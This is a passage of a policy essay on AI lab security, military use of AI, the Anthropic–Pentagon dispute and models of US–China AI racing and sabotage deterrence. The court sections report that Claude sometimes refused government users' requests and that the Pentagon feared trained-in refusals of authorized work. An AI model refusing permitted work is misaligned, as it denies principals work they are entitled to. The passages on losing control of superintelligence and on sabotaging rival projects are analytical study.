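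This is better evidence for the critics than the executive order is. Officials had theft in mind when they tried to stop a line of research, and the public didn't know for months. But the mathematics was dangerous whoever had it, so officials might have asked for the same pause without a Chinese threat. VandeHei also reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. Secrecy about an attack on encryption protects people until they can upgrade, but secrecy about an agency blocking products has no such benefit, and it prevents Congress and the public from judging whether the agency should have that power.

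### Nuclear secrecy after 1946

The United States has gone much further before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 classed all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power as "restricted data" unless the government released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home would have created a secret, even if no official had ever seen it. The law required FBI investigations of people who worked with restricted data, and it allowed the death penalty for some disclosures meant to harm the country.

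The law did little to preserve the American monopoly, which ended in 1949. It also shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, and Britain tested its own in 1952. Congress loosened the rules in 1954, partly so that private companies could develop nuclear power.

Officials also used secrecy to hide harm. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memo ordered staff to keep secret any document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Doctors had injected patients with plutonium, in most cases without their informed consent. A system built to protect bomb designs made it easy to hide these experiments, even though knowing the dose a patient received would not have helped the Soviet Union build a bomb.

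AI has no equivalent of the nuclear category of restricted data. Executive Order 14409 classifies a government test, but researchers may still publish their own discoveries unless another law or a contract forbids it. The nuclear case shows the danger of letting the same officials guard a secret and answer for the harm it conceals, because they then have a reason to classify too much.

### The China Initiative

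Counter-espionage also affects researchers. In November 2018, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets that benefited China. Prosecutors increasingly used it against academics whom they accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms.

Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) built a database of China Initiative cases for MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but that figure makes the program look weaker than it was, because many cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach in China.

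The program did catch spies. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors had less success against academics. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021 after a jury couldn't agree. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. A jury convicted Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas that April, but judges had thrown out all his convictions by July 2024. Prosecutors did win their case against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who isn't of Chinese descent, for lying about his Chinese funding and for tax offenses.

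The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said that he had found no racial bias in its decisions but that grouping the cases by country had created a harmful perception of bias. Prosecutors could still pursue theft cases, and two years later they charged Linwei Ding, the Google engineer.

Two surveys found that many scientists of Chinese descent were afraid. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (Lee and Li, 2021) reports a survey of 1,949 scientists at 83 American universities. About 51% of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 professors of Chinese origin, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and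 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and people who think about leaving often stay.

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations of foreign ties. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the publication records of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, before and after the investigations began. The output of the first group fell relative to the second, especially when the study weighted papers by their influence. The comparison accounts for anything that affected all international research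 equally, but not for problems specific to China, such as its long border closures during the pandemic.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of the pandemic problem. It used résumés and publications to follow students and scientists, and found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral program. Those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Anti-Chinese sentiment appeared to lower the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6%. The changes began before the China Initiative, so the study measures the effect of worsening relations as a whole, not just the prosecutions.

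Together, the studies make a loss of talent likely, but they can't show how much of it the prosecutions caused. Nobody can count the thefts the program deterred, either.

### Vetting at AI labs

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had tightened their vetting of employees and recruits because of fears of Chinese espionage. The five-tier scheme that Thiergart and colleagues propose would make such checks more systematic. Executive Order 14409 may add to them, since its terms for sharing models include insider risk, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know what those terms require.

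American law generally forbids private employers to reject people because of their national origin, but it makes an exception for jobs that require a security clearance. This is one way that moving from company security to government classification would change who can work on AI. A company can decide that a Chinese-born researcher is trustworthy, but that decision hardly matters if the job becomes classified and the researcher isn't a citizen.

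The loss could be large. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, studied the researchers who wrote the top fifth of papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied in China have since become citizens or could, so the 38% figure is not an estimate of how many people clearances would exclude. Still, given these numbers, it is hard to imagine staffing the field with Americans alone.

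A company's public statements can drive researchers away even when no formal rule excludes them. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that the company's anti-China statements accounted for about 40% of the decision. Anthropic had called China an "adversarial nation", a description Yao thought most colleagues disagreed with. This is only one person's account, but it links the departure directly to the security framing.

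Screening by nationality would also miss many insider threats. Google had employed Ding for about three years before the uploads began, so there was little for checks to find when he was hired. A system that flagged bulk copying of confidential documents might have caught him. Extra checks on Chinese staff would also have missed the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room. Monitoring what people do with sensitive files treats everyone alike and would also catch a disgruntled American.

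Driving out a trusted researcher can also help a rival directly. In 1950 American officials revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because they suspected him of Communist ties. They held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile development.

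## Military use and military control

Armed forces buy the same AI models that companies sell to banks and hospitals, so they can use a lab's work without owning the lab. Critics of the security framing fear that the military will come to control the lab anyway. Once people describe a model as a strategic asset that enemies want to steal, military leaders can claim a say in who uses it and on what terms. The critics also expect safety standards to weaken, because a careful two-year test can look like a delay that helps China.

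Either prediction could come true without the other. The Pentagon could dictate how it uses a model and still test the model thoroughly, or accept a company's conditions and hardly test the model at all.

### What military safety standards require

Weapons are meant to do harm, so military safety standards deal with unintended harm, such as a missile exploding on its own launcher. Under the main American standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers list the ways a system could cause an accident and rate each by severity and likelihood. They first try to eliminate each hazard through design, then to add safety devices, then warnings, and they rely on training and procedures last. An official must accept any remaining risk, and greater risks require a more senior official.

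None of this forbids dangerous systems, but engineers have to work out how dangerous a system is in a particular use, and someone has to take responsibility for using it anyway.

Civilian industries often use numerical "safety integrity levels" instead. These limit how often a protective system, such as an emergency shutoff, may fail when it is needed, from once in ten times at the lowest level to once in 10,000 at the highest.

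### Whether AI companies loosened the standards

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety organizations are replacing this kind of engineering with looser tests and using an arms race with China as the excuse. They call this "safety revisionism".

Khlaaf and Myers West contrast it with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. He developed these methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason to abandon them because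 of a supposed race with China.

Their best example is the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case then shows that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set the limit. They also object that companies promise a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how unlikely such an event has to be.

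A model can do well on general tests and still be bad at a particular military job. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. Yet according to Khlaaf and Myers West, Task Force Lima, a Pentagon task force on evaluating AI models, tested general capabilities as the companies do, and a unit for rapid experimentation followed it. They also describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead. A hazard analysis for that specific use should have caught the mistake.

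The strongest part of their argument is the demand for tests tied to a specific use. The Pentagon soon gave them better evidence that speed was taking priority. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

The paper is weaker on who is to blame. It shows that AI companies use safety terms loosely and that the Pentagon ran loose tests, but not that the companies caused the loose testing. The Pentagon already had MIL-STD-882 and could have applied it. A company that sells a model to millions of people also needs general tests to find out whether the model could help them hack a hospital, which a safety case for one weapon wouldn't show. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss many such dangers as speculative, which is harder to do after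 Mythos.

They also idealize the older standards somewhat. Starr himself thought military organizations, like autocracies, put their own survival ahead of the safety of individuals. A standard that the military wrote for itself is a strange model of democratic decision-making, even if it is good engineering.

### Anthropic's two red lines

Khlaaf and Myers West describe AI developers pushing the military to adopt their models too fast. In the best-documented dispute since then, the Pentagon pushed and the developer resisted.

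Anthropic had willingly supplied its Claude models to American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks targets and attacks them without a human decision.

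In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He said a promise to obey the law was not enough on surveillance, because AI allowed kinds of monitoring that existing law didn't anticipate.

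In January, Hegseth issued a strategy that the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, presented as a plan for "military AI dominance". According to Defense One (2026), the strategy applied the Pentagon's demand to every contract for AI services, requiring each to include "any lawful use" language.

Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over a military raid. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at Palantir, a software company that works with the military, thought Anthropic disapproved of Claude's use in the raid and told the Pentagon so. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

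On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he might declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who could sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

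### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic went to two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The law in the California case covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging a national security system. Congress passed it out of concern about global supply chains, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

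On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it, or see what the military asked it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

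The other law, from 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to use against an American company. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ban, saying it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the ban, two to one.

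In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

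The courts' verdicts differ more than their views of the technology. Anthropic can't interfere with a model that the military is already running, but it decides how to train the next one. The courts disagree over whether this power, which any developer ordinarily has, makes Anthropic a security risk. If it does, the label could fit any AI company that trains its models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, complains that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

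On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

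The government was divided over the ban from the start. The NSA kept using Mythos Preview, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. By then, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

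### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, while both cases were still open, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set a policy on suppliers like Anthropic for the whole national security establishment. It replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that people depend on for their missions, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

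The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year when national security requires it. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this rule as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute.

An army can reasonably insist that a supplier can't switch off its software in the middle of a battle. The California court found that Anthropic already had no such power over its deployed models. A contract that lists prohibited uses is different, and the memorandum, unlike Hegseth's strategy, doesn't mention "any lawful use". But the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the termination rule to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If officials also read it that way, a company will have to give up those limits to keep its contracts.

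The memorandum's position on safety standards is harder to classify. It calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable, requires testing, forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible. Klare sees it as part of a more cautious approach in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). The privacy group EPIC thinks it supports civil liberties only in words, as it argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

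Much of the memorandum's effect depends on documents that it ordered but did not contain, including a classified annex and an update, due within 90 days, to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. That directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Fudan University also points out that the memorandum doesn't settle whether Congress, the courts or the president sets the limits on military AI.

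### Whether fear of theft explains the dispute

The government's concern in the dispute was that a supplier had too much control over its own product, which had little to do with fear of theft. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the military fights, and Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over operations. In the four-page memo that served as the official justification, Michael warned that Anthropic itself might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war.

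The Pentagon also had enough reason to make its demands without any campaign about spies. It had used Claude for more than a year and wanted to use it more widely, and like many large customers it preferred a contract without conditions. It also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that they had never raised such concerns, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, for its classified networks. These reasons explain why it wanted a different supplier, but not why it tried to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business. The California court found that it wanted to make an example of a critic.

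Rivalry with other countries did matter. Hegseth's strategy called the adoption of military AI a race and said that the United States must build on its lead over its adversaries, but also that commercial innovation was driving the race, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A commander who thinks China will deploy AI sooner has a reason to cut testing short, whether China stole its models or built them. The critics therefore have a stronger case when they say that talk of a race lowers military standards than when they blame warnings about theft.

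The government did use counter-espionage laws, meant for saboteurs, against an American company in a contract dispute, much as it later used export controls to shut down Anthropic's public models. But Congress had passed both laws by 2018, years before anyone campaigned to protect model weights from theft.

The June memorandum links protection to military use by combining faster adoption of AI with guarding models from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies are to help "willing" companies by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and defending against distillation. A company that relies on this help might find it harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms. But Anthropic's history suggests that companies can resist the pressure. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even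 though the Pentagon had vetted it for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance.

### Whether a national asset can refuse

Some critics think Anthropic had already undermined its own refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) began by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic enemies. He added that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. If a product is that important to the nation's survival, it is hard to see why a private company should decide when the nation may use it.

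Discussing Mythos, the Cairo Review argues that a company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to sell normally has accepted the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. The article also faults Anthropic for mixing the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that America should keep a decisive lead over China. Hegseth followed similar logic when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to treat Claude as essential and compel Anthropic to supply it.

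The argument is weaker against Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons than against its other red line. A company that makes a vital helicopter engine can still warn the army that the engine fails in sandstorms, and the more the army depends on the engine, the more it needs that warning. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was a warning of this kind. But under a standard like MIL-STD-882, the engineer reports the hazard and an official decides whether to accept it, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep that decision for itself.

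The objection to surveillance rested more on a judgment about democracy, and an elected government can claim a better right than a company to make that judgment. That claim is weakest when the government itself might threaten democracy, which is the danger Amodei had in mind. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and the public, rather than technologists, to decide which risks society accepts, so their principle counts against Anthropic here too but doesn't support Hegseth. If Congress banned both uses, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them, whichever company the Pentagon bought from.

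## Whether better security makes the United States and China race harder

Hegseth wanted the military to adopt AI quickly because he believed the United States was in a race with China. Critics of the security framing say that talk of theft and espionage intensifies this race. Such talk could do so by changing what each government expects the other to do. Better security could also intensify the race, because making a powerful model harder to copy changes what a country gains by building it first. Either can happen without the other. For example, a company can secure its models without mentioning China.

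### What theft does to the value of winning

If spies can easily copy the winner's model, the loser will soon have it too, so winning is worth little and losing is less frightening. Neither country then has much reason to cut corners to finish first. If better security lets the winner keep its model to itself, the gap between winning and losing grows, and both countries have a stronger reason to hurry.

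But security also makes a lead last longer, which leaves more time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued. In the Forethought note on merging AI companies, Hadshar and Davidson point out that a country's effective lead is shorter when a rival might steal its work. Better protection therefore lengthens the effective American lead, which they think probably reduces racing.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose racing, meaning skipping some safety work, raises a country's chance of winning by 0.2. Winning is worth 100 points more than losing, but with probability *t* the loser steals the winner's model, which erases the difference. The expected gain from racing is then 0.2 × (1 − *t*) × 100. Skipping the safety work also makes accidents more likely, which loses the country 10 points.

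Suppose also that the winner is 12 months ahead and that a theft would wipe out its lead. On average, it keeps 12 × (1 − *t*) months of that lead. It wants to pause for six months to make sure it can control what it has built.

| | Theft likely (*t* = 0.8) | Theft unlikely (*t* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from racing | 4 points | 16 points |
| Is racing worth a safety cost of 10? | No | Yes |
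| Lead that survives, on average | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |
| Is there time for a six-month pause? | No | Yes |

With these numbers, better security gives both countries a reason to race and gives the winner time to pause. Other numbers would produce only one of these effects. If skipping safety work carried an 18-point penalty, racing wouldn't be worthwhile even at *t* = 0.2, so better security would only make the pause possible. If the winner were only six months ahead, it would keep an average of 4.8 months of that lead at *t* = 0.2. That is too short for the pause, so better security would only encourage racing.

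The averages also make a pause look slightly better than it is, because a lead is either kept whole or lost. At *t* = 0.2, a leader that stops work has an 80% chance of keeping its full one-year lead and a 20% chance of discovering, perhaps too late, that a rival has been using its model all along. A nervous government might refuse to pause at those odds.

The incentive to race affects both countries from the beginning, whereas a longer lead helps only if one of them pulls ahead and then decides to slow down. That is one reason to worry more about the incentive to race. Another is that, according to figures Abiri cites, the American advantage was nearly gone by early 2025, which left little lead for security to protect.

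However, much of lab security has little influence on a race between states. Moving up to SL3 hardly changes *t* for China, because RAND didn't design that level to stop a state. The effects in the table matter only near the top of the scale, where a lab might keep out a determined state.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study an extreme case in which nobody can keep a lead. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that sets the same share for all three, this progress takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from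 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than the exact figures.

Most of the gap in catastrophe risk comes from the contest for the prize. When Gan removes the contest first and leaves the labs' other incentives alone, more than 90% of the gap disappears, though the share is smaller if the risk starts lower or if Gan removes the incentives in a different order. Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its findings at once. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research makes every lab's models more dangerous, including its own, so the labs slow to the pace of the common rule.

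If every lab could instantly steal from every other, the effect would be much the same, so the model supports the idea that security can intensify a race. But the labs in Gan's model choose their research share once and can't change it. They can't build a lead and then pause to check their work, so the model can't show how much a protected lead would help. Real theft is also slow and one-sided, and the victim may not know about it.

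Security might also affect the country that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a game where they chose between safe and unsafe development, under three levels of maximum risk to themselves. Falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. If governments behave the same way, American security could make China less careful by closing off one way of catching up. Players in a game are a weak guide to what a government would do, but the result fits the reasoning above about losers with more to lose.

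### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Strict security often brings secrecy about how far a lab has got, and theorists disagree about whether that makes a race more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument that ignorance can be safer. In its model, each team has a random level of capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

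A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind if a rival wins safely, while a team with *e* = 1 considers that as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose complete safety, and the formulas give no chance of disaster. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. When the leading team can see a rival close behind, it drops precautions to stay in front. Its safety level is the gap between the two teams' capabilities divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

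Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but it has exceptions. If *e* and *μ* are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when everyone's capability is public and 78% when each team knows only its own. They also warn in a footnote that secrecy can prevent the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They could avoid the risk by keeping pace with safety research, but each wants to be ahead of the other.

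If firms' newest models stay hidden for a time *L* before release, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can race for that long before its rival finds out, gaining a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). If safety advances at half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, that firm's lead equals three months of work at top speed.

Whether that temptation ruins the understanding depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the danger is low, the firms won't keep to a slow pace, however short the delay. If the danger is high enough, they can keep to it even with long delays. In between, they can do so only if the delay is short. Racing also remains a stable outcome however short the delay, so openness makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. The model describes companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

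The two models produce different results mainly because their players have different choices. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once. A team that learns its rival is close can take more risk, but it can't offer to slow down if the rival does, or punish the rival for speeding up. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can do both, but only if they can observe each other.

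The two models also deal with different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when a team knows how capable its rival is, while Fudenberg and Koh are more concerned with whether a firm can tell that its rival has broken an understanding. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to most of the race, because governments and companies can watch and respond to each other over several years. Armstrong and colleagues' model may describe the end of the race better, if each side has to make one last decision before it can see what the other has done.

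*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), adds trust as a factor. In its model, a firm that stops developing cannot restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both keep racing until disaster strikes.

When firms trust each other a little more, learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can at first make cooperation harder. Two firms might be willing to stop together on an agreed date, but if each will soon learn whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it knows. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together fails once the average delay in finding out whether a rival has stopped drops below about 2.3 units of time. Cooperation returns only when the delay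 is below about 0.6, because a firm that stops first can then count on a willing rival to follow almost immediately.

In these models, hostile rhetoric looks more dangerous than better security. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with two teams, *μ* = 1 and all capabilities public, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. A speech that persuades Americans that China is the type that never slows down, whatever America does, also lowers trust. None of the models shows that speeches change what governments believe, but if they do, more hostility and less trust make disaster more likely.

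A lab can guard its weights and still reveal how capable its newest model is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an independent evaluator work inside a company and track its unreleased models. Outsiders would then learn what new models can do sooner, without anyone getting a copy of the weights.

Racing can also cause secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the dangers harder. A lab's secrecy is therefore weak evidence that the security framing caused it, since the lab may just be trying to win the race.

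### Why the reasons to race may be reasons not to

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions of people who want America to race, but argue that these are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, perhaps by disabling its enemies' nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

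A government that believes these things about its rival's project has a reason to attack it before it succeeds, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centers in the hope of avoiding a full war. If the project survives, its owner has to control a system that could defeat the armies of great powers and that it probably built in a hurry. If the owner does control the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country has over foreigners, so an American victory could end American democracy instead of protecting it.

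The problem gets worse whether or not China can steal the project's work. If it can, the United States loses the lead it paid for, and if it can't, China may decide that it has to attack. Heavy security could make an attack easier, because gathering the work in a few guarded places leaves fewer targets to hit. The prize effect from the earlier illustration applies here too, but a country with more to lose from coming second may go to war as well as speed up its own work.

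Katzke and Futerman think governments could still avoid the race, because they see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. People who consider the race inevitable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

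With those payoffs, neither side needs to trust the other much. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. Inspections could miss a lot and still provide that much confidence.

But this conclusion holds only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If a country that raced alone got 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice however much it trusted the other country, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Better security raises the payoff from racing alone, because a country that wins can keep what it has won. A high risk of losing control of the technology lowers that payoff. So a government's choice depends heavily on how safe it thinks the technology is.

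Another of their examples shows how a government that cares about survival could still choose to race. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, so they go ahead because 10% is the lower risk. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would change their minds, and they could sign it without putting humanity before the nation.

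*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. Treating the rival's behavior as fixed leaves out this drawback.

*The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who share its assumptions, as Aschenbrenner largely does. It applies less to a government that expects AI to bring a steady series of smaller advantages. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, but they expected a superintelligence project to stand out from the rest of the industry. That looks less likely now that the companies pursuing the most advanced AI also sell it to banks and hospitals.

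### Deterrence that depends on seeing inside

A few months after *The Manhattan Trap*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using a similar fear as a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that great powers would sabotage any rival that seemed about to dominate the world with AI. If every government knows this, none should try to dominate. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

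A country can't sabotage a project that it can't find or reach, so the arrangement depends on espionage and on data centers that remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore regard hardened data centers as destabilizing, like the missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union limited in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles might have been tempted to strike first, and a country whose data center is safe from sabotage might be tempted to try to dominate its rivals.

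That conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the labs. The conflict is only partial, because some measures that stop a thief from copying weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave a building, don't hide the building or protect it from a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that criminals and terrorists will get capable AI hackers, which is a reason to guard weights. But the completely isolated networks of SL5 would make a project much harder to watch or disable from a distance. That would leave a frightened rival with fewer covert options, and its other options include bombing.

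Jason Ross Arnold, who wants military-grade security for the most dangerous models, thinks the plan requires more of spies than they can deliver. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold points out that a country can count its rival's chips and data centers and still miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors' models. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to react, or in one of a dozen labs that nobody was watching closely.

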